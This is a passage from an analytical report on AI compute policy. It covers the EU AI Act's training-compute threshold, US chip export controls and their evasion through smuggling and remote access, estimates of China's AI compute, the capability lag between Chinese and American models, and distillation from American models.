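*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update the limit, but it had not committed to doing so. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note had listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still gives the figure as 10^25. These reports provide a rough forecast but no count of the models that now have duties. The number of companies that received information requests, about 30, can't replace that count because a company can have several models above the limit or none.

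Public information about compute is patchy. Meta published the size of Llama 3 405B and the amount of data it used, so anyone can calculate its training compute. Digital Magazin notes that developers have published no official figures for models in the class of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, and that the available numbers are estimates. EU notifications don't fill this gap for outsiders, because developers send them to the Commission.

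It is unclear whether any developer has deliberately stayed below a limit to avoid duties. An unusual number of models just under 10^25 FLOP would be one sign, but outside estimates are too rough to tell reliably whether a model is above or below that limit. A smaller training run alone is not enough evidence, since a developer can have commercial reasons for one, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

A developer planning a model only slightly above the EU limit would lose little performance by staying below it. Under the relation Mertens and colleagues estimated, cutting training compute from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP would lower a 50% benchmark score to about 49%. Cutting it to the same level from 10^26 would lower a 50% score to about 31%. The leading companies therefore have little reason to stay below the limit, while a smaller developer close to it could avoid months of testing and paperwork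 with a loss of performance that its customers might not notice.

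## Chip export controls: from a licence requirement to usable compute

Nobody can show that an AI developer has kept a model just below a legal limit, but chipmakers have done the equivalent openly. Nvidia designed several chips for China around the exact figures in American export rules, and Washington then changed the figures. The rules apply to individual chips, but their purpose is to reduce all the computing power that Chinese developers can use, which is a sum:

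usable compute = chips bought before the rules + lawful sales since + diverted chips + remote access + domestic production

Diverted chips are controlled chips that reach a user or country without the required licence. A new restriction usually targets one of the five terms, and the others can grow in response.

### How a chip comes under control

BIS works out a chip's TPP from the manufacturer's own performance claims. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula:

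TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate (in trillions per second) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, so it counts as two operations. An H100 can do 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates a second with 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, can do 74 trillion, which gives a TPP of 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368.

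Under the first limits, introduced in October 2022, a chip needed a licence if its rating reached 4,800 and it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. For Chinese customers, Nvidia introduced the A800, which had the same rating of 4,992 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It then modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. Both new chips were legal to sell, and DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s.

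In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the data-exchange test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control, and added a test of performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. The strictest controls now began at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 5.92. Milder controls began at 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 fell below both of the milder limits, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It also had more memory than the H100, and faster memory, which is useful when a model is answering users but is not counted in TPP.

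In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too. By August it had agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Officials fitted these limits to existing products. BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, just under the limit.

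| Chip | TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | Free until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Free until April 2025 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Licence needed; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | Licence needed; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | Licence needed; too fast for the January 2026 policy |

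### Reversals in Washington and Beijing

The equations borrowed from monetary policy assume that a government can choose a setting for its policy instrument and keep it there, which the United States has had trouble doing with chip export controls.

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That same month, the Trump administration dropped the rule after protests from industry and allied governments. The replacement it promised took eighteen months. In the meantime, companies could not be sure which parts of the old rule still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*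 (2026).

The government suspended another rule after about six weeks. The rule, which BIS introduced on 30 September 2025, extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to the firms they own. The suspension runs from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025) and was a concession in a trade truce with China.

In June 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters still needed licences to supply companies headquartered in China, but added that legitimate data-centre operators did not have to stop using the chips they already had (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026).

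The H200 is the clearest case of an export rule that had no effect. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales to China, and the January rule replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Exporters had to show that the sales would not leave American buyers short, Chinese customers had to adopt compliance procedures, and the chips had to undergo independent testing in the United States. Beijing resisted because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and by mid-May 2026 Nvidia had sold no H200s under the policy. Shipments do not seem to have picked up since. In November, Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* still described Nvidia as having lost China's domestic market. The importing government therefore also influences lawful sales, and its resistance can cancel out a loosening of controls just as smuggling can weaken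 a ban.

Disagreement inside the American government is part of the trouble. Although BIS belongs to the Commerce Department, it announced its November 2026 rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Rhodium Group's December 2026 research note *Recursive Self-Denial* describes two possible courses, bargaining with China over the controls or enforcing them firmly, and presents something in between as more likely than either. This uncertainty gives Chinese companies reason to buy American chips whenever they can while preparing to use Huawei's, and both responses weaken the next control.

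### Adding up China's compute

Estimates of China's total computing power use H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same amount. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the Russian technology site ServerNews, reports a later Institute for Progress estimate of 4.6 million, with about a million of that rented abroad. In late November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated with a new model that rented chips made up roughly a fifth of the total, compared with more than a third in ChinaTalk's April estimate. It put the rented clusters suitable for frontier work at roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents, which would make the total about 6 million.

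The institute's figures allow a rough breakdown for 2026:

| Source | H100 equivalents | How the figure arises |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | About 1 million | Institute's estimate; ChinaTalk's is about 1.2 million |
| Diverted chips | About 0.9 million | A fifth of the institute's total |
| Older purchases, lawful sales and domestic chips together | About 2.7 million | What remains |
| Total | 4.6 million | ChinaTalk's April range was 1.8–4.8 million |

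The third row combines three of the five terms because the institute's published totals do not separate them. It includes the A800s, H800s and H20s that Nvidia sold legally. A million H20s equal only about 150,000 H100s by TPP, although they are more useful than that for serving users.

Officials could not tell from any estimate of total compute whether the November rule had worked. If the rule removed half of the rented compute, the loss would be about half a million H100 equivalents, while ChinaTalk's April range alone is three million wide. Officials would have to look at rented compute directly, which is one reason the rule makes data centres identify their customers.

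The sum also leaves out the American computing power that runs Chinese models at no expense to their developers. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American cloud infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. When a customer in Ohio runs an open-weight Chinese model on an American server, the developer needs no chips to serve that customer. It can keep more of its own chips for training, though it may earn nothing from the customer.

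### Diversion

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, as Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports. Its estimate was the middle of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. For 2026, the Institute for Progress assumes that smuggling takes 4% of what American chipmakers planned to produce, or 276,000 chips.

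Chip counts can mislead because newer chips provide much more compute each. A B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, has a TPP of 54,000, so 276,000 of them would provide about as much compute as 940,000 H100s. The institute's estimate that smuggled chips make up a fifth of China's compute is therefore plausible only if a large share of those chips are recent models.

Trade records offer an independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it could also arise because customs offices classify goods differently and can disagree about where a shipment in transit came from. At $40,000 a chip, including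 its share of the server, $3 billion would buy 75,000 chips. That is about half of the 2024 estimate, though it covers one country over two years, so the two methods at least give figures of a similar size.

In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to study how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. The routes included university purchases and shipments through South-East Asia. Kondi also traced the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips and was already under American scrutiny.

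Black-market chip prices also doubled in the months before July 2026, according to Expansión, which cites the Financial Times. Rising demand could explain part of this, but enforcement would also raise prices if it were making chips harder to get. In that case, the controls work partly like a tax that a rich company can afford but a university or start-up may not.

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas from a Texas company and its owner, who had illegally exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Fortune puts another smuggling scandal, involving the server maker Super Micro, at $2.5 billion. These sums are small compared with the estimates of smuggled compute, so either most smuggling goes unpunished or the estimates are too high.

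The Megaspeed affair has had the largest political effect. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing power in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese customers. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but this remains unproven. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. A month later Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected its sites with Singapore's police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry. Its statement in November 2026 still referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

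Singapore confirmed that it had investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have gone on elsewhere. Malaysia opened its own inquiry, and its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. About two weeks later, ChinaTalk reported that Trump had successfully pressed the board to reinstate him. Meanwhile, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that Commerce had been slow to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the delay was deliberate, not caused by difficulty tracing the chips.

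### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Megaspeed's ordinary business of renting out chips that stay in South-East Asia looked legal at the time. After October 2023, exporters could not send advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. Few people thought this rule covered a Chinese company that only used chips over a network. As this rental business grew, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

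The November 2026 rule targets this business. Morrison Foerster confirm that it took effect on publication in the Federal Register, on 19 November, not immediately, as ETV Bharat reported. Anyone with a shipment already on its way had 30 days to complete it under the old rules.

The main provision requires a licence if a supplier knows that a foreign data centre will give restricted companies more than 12 million TPP. Restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Far fewer than 760 of the newer chips exceed the limit, since 334 B200s or 223 B300s are enough. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice this limit each year without a licence.

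BIS adds up the chips in linked data centres, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting capacity between sites that work as one pool. It counts unlinked sites separately, which means a Chinese company could still rent several small clusters in different places to serve its users.

Because the rule depends on what a supplier "knows", suppliers could otherwise avoid it easily by not asking questions. BIS therefore expects a chip seller to obtain the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre refuses to provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The checks also extend to intermediaries. According to Holland & Knight, a licence may be necessary even when a non-Chinese customer of the data centre is training models for a Chinese company.

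The controls continue after the sale. An operator that bought chips for European customers needs permission to rent them to Chinese customers later. This can apply even to chips that are already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

To limit diversion, a separate provision now requires sellers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. Commerce has also said that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or blacklisting. The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence.

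The main exceptions and gaps are:

- Data centres may supply any amount of compute for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify.
- Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent do not need the new licence in the five countries, if the supplier reports monthly. They have no such exemption from the data-centre control.
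- Most advanced chips for the United Arab Emirates need a licence, but BIS presumes that it will approve the application. Certain preapproved buyers need none, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).
- Chips inside the United States are outside the text of the rule, so a Chinese company can still rent them there.

The last gap may be the most serious. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point. American officials could observe such rentals far more easily than rentals in Malaysia, but Chinese developers would still have the compute.

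BIS also has wide discretion. It expects about a hundred more licence applications a year and will decide them case by case, but it has not published the factors it will consider. If it approves most of them, the rule will mainly produce information about who rents what. BIS also has not explained what happens to a data centre that applies on time but has no answer when its 90 days run out.

The legal basis is uncertain too. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, but it never became law. WilmerHale note that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new power. BIS now maintains that part of the restriction has applied since 2023, because chips were already "for" a Chinese company if it remotely used more than half of the data centre's compute. It says exporters who broke the requirement should report themselves. Morrison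 Foerster call these claims contestable. A court that rejected them could weaken the rule, but companies that fear prosecution for past sales may leave the Chinese rental business whatever a court decides.

### Chinese chipmaking

Opponents argue that the controls speed up the development of China's chip industry. This is plausible, because a ban on American chips sends customers to Huawei that it would otherwise have to win on quality, and Huawei's engineers learn from those customers' complaints. Jensen Huang has also repeatedly said that letting Nvidia sell more in China would benefit the United States.

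Some recent events fit this view. DeepSeek has chosen Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main training chip for its next flagship model, V5. Huawei says it has put more than 1,000 Atlas 900 A3 systems into operation, and that its Ascend 960DT training chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

Output at Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, is still small. ServerNews cites an Epoch AI estimate that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will supply less than 4% as much computing power as those Nvidia ships worldwide. The Institute for Progress assumes that smugglers take 4% of American chipmakers' planned production. If both figures are about right, smuggling brings China at least as much new computing power in 2026 as Huawei does.

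Only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China up to 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, Expansión reports, citing figures from Chinese companies. Most of the large technology groups still depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, for their main training work.

The controls help explain the low output. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) restricted its export in December 2024, and Epoch AI considers the shortage of this memory the main obstacle to higher Chinese production. The controls on finished chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment limit how many it can make. The second effect seems stronger for now, but that could change quickly if a Chinese company learned to make the memory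 in large volumes, because the demand already exists.

It is also hard to say how much of the demand comes from American policy. Beijing was subsidising chipmaking long before 2022, and in 2026 it resisted H200 purchases that Washington was willing to license, even though the H200 was better than Huawei's chips. Beijing would therefore probably have supported Huawei without the controls, though perhaps less urgently and with fewer willing customers.

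### How much of a cut remains

Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that China's compute would rise from 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million by the end of 2027. Rented compute would grow fastest, from about 1 million to 2.8 million. Its share of the total would rise from nearly a quarter at the end of 2026 to about a third a year later, as Singh reports. The rule therefore affects future growth more than existing supply, and its effect depends on how much of the lost compute Chinese companies replace from other sources.

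| Rented compute at the end of 2027 | Share of the loss replaced | China's total | Change from forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million (forecast) | – | 8.8 million | – |
| 1 million (no growth) | None | 7.0 million | −20% |
| 1 million (no growth) | Half | 7.9 million | −10% |
| None | None | 6.0 million | −32% |
| None | Half | 7.4 million | −16% |

In every row, China still has more compute than in 2026. Even if all foreign rentals ended and nothing replaced them, its supply would grow by about 30%.

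In the third row, Chinese companies replace half of the loss, so they have to find 0.9 million H100 equivalents elsewhere. Smuggling them would mean doubling the stock of smuggled compute in about a year, just as sellers to Malaysia and Singapore start to need licences. Huawei would have to produce far more than it does now, when memory is already scarce. Lawful H200 purchases could fill the gap if Beijing relented and BIS approved them. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so 900,000 chips would be enough. Renting in the United States would require only a contract and available capacity. Washington could therefore block the two easiest routes itself, by refusing H200 licences and extending the rule to American data centres.

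The cut could be deeper for frontier training than these totals suggest. ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters provide a fifth of all China's compute but a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. The share is higher for training because rented chips tend to sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. They also tend to be newer. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims to have found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed recent models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. If he is right, the companies must have rented or smuggled them. A thousand older chips scattered over several Chinese cities would be a poor replacement for a thousand Blackwell chips in one building in Malaysia, even if their total TPP were the same.

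## Whether chip controls have slowed Chinese AI

Four years after the first controls on AI chips, Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, yet their best models are not far behind. Until July 2026, American officials and AI executives had taken comfort in estimates that Chinese models lagged by six to twelve months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached third place in a worldwide ranking of model intelligence, as The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported, but by mid-September it was ninth. The rankings don't show whether the controls work, because we don't know how Chinese models would have ranked without them.

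### The missing comparison

The effect of the controls is the current lag of Chinese models minus the lag they would have had without controls. Only the current lag is observable. If Chinese models are seven months behind, the controls may have caused all of that lag, or none of it if the models would have trailed by seven months anyway.

The comparisons economists would normally use to measure a policy's effect don't work well for chip controls. Epoch AI's capability scores begin in January 2023, three months after the first AI chip controls, so they can't be used to compare China's lag before and after the policy. Economists could also compare China with a similar country, but no other country has both an AI industry like China's and free access to American chips.

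Comparing developers within China is more promising. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than their rivals do, so the November 2026 rule should delay them more. But American companies, which accuse both developers of distillation, were strengthening their defences against it at about the same time, which could also explain a delay. No such comparison appears to have been published yet. ChinaTalk's estimate that remote access is worth six months of AI lead comes from a model, not from observed delays.

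AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) considers what would have happened to Chinese chipmaking without controls. It argues that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would have bought ASML's best machines from 2019 and might have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. For models, the article concludes that the controls have not seriously slowed improvement, mainly because Chinese benchmark scores are close to American ones. This conclusion doesn't take into account how well Chinese models would have scored without the controls.

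Without the controls, China might have had roughly twice its present compute. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think-tank, McGuire writes that China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. He assumes that Nvidia makes 6.75 million AI chips in 2026. If China had bought a fifth of them, and all were B300s, they would equal about 4.6 million H100s, which is the Institute for Progress's estimate of China's entire stock. The rough doubling also counts chips China would have bought in earlier years, and leaves out the rented and smuggled chips it would no longer have needed. By the delay formula used earlier, halving a developer's compute sets it back by two to four months.

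That would be a noticeable part of the observed lag but not all of it. The estimate assumes that Beijing would have let its companies keep buying chips and that they could have paid for them. It also leaves out the experiments they would have run with the extra chips, so the true delay could be longer.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI uses its combined index of benchmarks to measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and finds the last date on which the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

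The scores are uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scores 144.6, with an interval from 141.0 to 147.2. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval's width equals about five months of progress.

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the lag between open and closed models can stand in for the lag between Chinese and American ones. Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026, compared with three months in its analysis of earlier models. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, found in July 2026 that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The institute had put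 the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025. It was mainly concerned about cyber abilities, and The Decoder reports that it considers them a lasting risk once developers have published the weights.

The US government's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It had found in CAISI's November 2025 evaluation that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model so far but still behind. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated a lag of about eight months. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task is:

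p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and converts θ to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. On tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek's model would succeed about 7% of the time.

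| Source | Comparison | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
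| DeepSeek's own results, in CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | About 2 months |

The last two rows describe the same model. On tests that DeepSeek chose, it looked about as good as two-month-old American models. It also did well on some of CAISI's tests, scoring 90% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (GPT-5.5 scored 96%) and 97% on a mathematics competition (100%). But it scored only 44% on a private software test (GPT-5.5 scored 78%) and 46% on abstract reasoning puzzles (79%). Developers can tune a model to public tests, so private ones are probably a better guide to how it will do on unfamiliar work.

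CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests it may have a political agenda. The article notes that the gap widens in CAISI's chart but stays roughly constant in the index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. In CAISI's favour, it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores. Its cyber estimate for Kimi K3 is less reliable because it uses a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

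*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap in October at around 3%, the lowest on record. A percentage like this can't be converted into a delay. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind overall but only three points behind GPT-5.5 on the mathematics competition, because both models scored near the top of that test.

By late November the gap seemed to be widening again. Ahmed reports that the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that gap comes from tests recently added to the index, on which Chinese models do somewhat worse. Ahmed also cites an Epoch AI comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5, which found a gap of six to seven months, close to the long-run average.

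### Why a growing compute gap may not lengthen the lag

Open models trail closed models by an average of four months, which corresponds to eight points on Epoch AI's index. At 14 points a year, eight points should take about seven months. The two figures differ because the frontier moves in jumps. If an American company releases a model eight points better than a rival's, the gap in points opens at once, but the gap in months starts at zero and grows by one day each day. The lag in months therefore understates a sudden American advance at first.

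Followers can also offset a compute disadvantage by copying. If the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16-fold a year, the median rate in the MIRI analysis of catch-up, a developer with a fifth of the compute that went into the leader's model can match it after about seven months. A developer with a tenth would need about ten months. If the rate rose to 52-fold a year, the developer with a tenth would also need only about seven months, so the lag would be the same even though the compute gap had doubled.

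Chinese developers have built capable models with very little compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a fifth as much as GPT-4. It scores 145 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. The American model Grok 4 scores only two points higher than Kimi K2 Thinking, although Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is more than a hundred times higher. Grok 4 was an inefficient model, so this comparison understates the importance of the compute gap.

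### Training runs, experiments and users

A developer short of compute can make its training runs smaller, run fewer experiments or serve fewer users. Benchmark scores mostly reflect the first two, and only after a delay.

The evidence on training runs comes mainly from people inside the companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to AI Frontiers. DeepSeek again named compute as a constraint in its December 2025 technical paper on V3.2, according to McGuire. Zhipu designed GLM-5.5 with roughly 3 trillion parameters. When it fell behind schedule, the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Zhipu claims that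 a new design makes GLM-5.4 as good as models three or four times its size. A person familiar with Moonshot told the newspaper that the company's next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to the middle of 2027 and that computing capacity within China could not replace what Moonshot rents abroad.

These statements are useful but not neutral, because blaming chips for a delay gives a company an excuse to offer investors and an argument for looser controls.

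There is less direct evidence about experiments, since companies rarely publish how many they run. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese developers concentrate on efficiency partly because they lack large-scale compute and capital. CAISI's evaluations are consistent with that. In its first tests of DeepSeek's models, in 2025, CAISI found them behind American models on cost as well as performance. By May 2026 it had found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Scarcity may have encouraged this improvement, and Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress. However, a developer with more chips could use the same methods to train a better model. The controls would have sped up progress overall only if the new methods were worth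 more than the missing compute and developers were unlikely to find them otherwise.

The clearest signs of a shortage are in Chinese developers' trouble serving users. DeepSeek restricted access to its models after releasing R1 in January 2025, presumably because it could not meet demand. When Zhipu released GLM-4.7 in December 2025, demand overwhelmed its servers and it cut daily new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of their earlier number, according to the Asia Society. Such shortages may have causes other than export controls. McGuire notes that Nvidia can barely keep up with demand inside the United States, where no controls apply. According to press reports cited by AI Frontiers, up to 80% of China's AI chips may be idle, many of them in data centres that state-owned companies manage badly. China's best developers could therefore have too few good clusters even while much of the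 country's total capacity is wasted.

### Old chips and shared methods

DeepSeek's success in January 2025, still the most popular evidence that the controls failed, is weak evidence about the current controls because DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Washington did not restrict until October 2023. Gregory Allen, in testimony to a House committee, also warned against comparing the $5 million DeepSeek reported for the model with the hundreds of millions American companies spend on development. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, adds that Chinese companies had stockpiled chips before the rules took effect. The episode therefore can't show how well a Chinese developer would do with only the chips the later rules allow.

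Copying published methods also reduces the harm from a compute shortage. But it would have helped Chinese developers even without chip controls, so not all of the benefit counts as evidence against the policy.

### Distillation from American models

Distillation between companies passes on much more than a paper does. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the expensive part of the training. In reinforcement learning, a model may make many failed attempts for each success, but a copier can train on the successes alone. Answers that include the model's step-by-step reasoning are especially valuable, which is why American developers hide much of it.

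Anthropic's accusations of September 2026 covered nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude and named Alibaba as well as Moonshot and Zhipu, according to The Business Times. Suppose each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, or 4 × 10^11 in all. Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on all of them once would take:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^11) = 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 2% of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking. The length of the exchanges is a guess, but the compute would still be small if they were several times longer, and several companies shared the total. A cap on chips would hardly affect this part of training.

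Distillation can't replace pretraining, though. The copying model needs enough general ability to learn from its teacher's answers, and it can't easily surpass the teacher in what it copies. In VOA's report, Chan expects measures against distillation to affect Chinese developers sooner than limits on remote access will, because those measures interfere with post-training for the smaller releases between flagships.

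OpenAI reported that it had disrupted an attempt to extract protected reasoning from its models, and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of aggressive distillation, The Korea Times reports. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Those changes could have improved K3 even if Moonshot also trained it on Claude's answers.

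Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, according to *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, published by the Ukrainian site GSMinfo. Reuters also reported, according to the same article, that Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models now that answers from OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to get. Training on American models' outputs therefore seems to be widespread, but this evidence doesn't measure how much it adds to Chinese models' capability.

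Two pieces of evidence suggest distillation's contribution is substantial. One of The Business Times' sources said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason for GLM-5.5's delay, which would make little sense if Zhipu did not need the American models' outputs. Kimi K3 was also well behind American models at developing software exploits, which The Decoder considers consistent with distillation. American companies restrict answers about exploits, so there would be less to copy. But a developer that put more effort into ordinary coding would produce the same pattern.

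If distillation contributes a lot, it partly replaces the compute that the chip controls take away. Blocking distillation would then make the controls more effective, and any growth in the lag in 2027 would be the result of both the blocking and the controls.

### Three views of the controls

McGuire argues that the controls are working and that their effect will grow. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's at the end of 2025, and he expected it to be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Even if Huawei produced far more than most estimates suggest, its total output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. The compute in a frontier training run was growing about fourfold a year. On this view, Chinese developers stayed close while runs were small enough for stockpiled and rented chips, but clever methods will not make up for a shortage that gets worse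 every year. The Asia Society article adds that having to use Huawei's chips is itself a disadvantage. SMIC, which makes them, has a most advanced process that is an estimated 40–50% more expensive than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many working chips.

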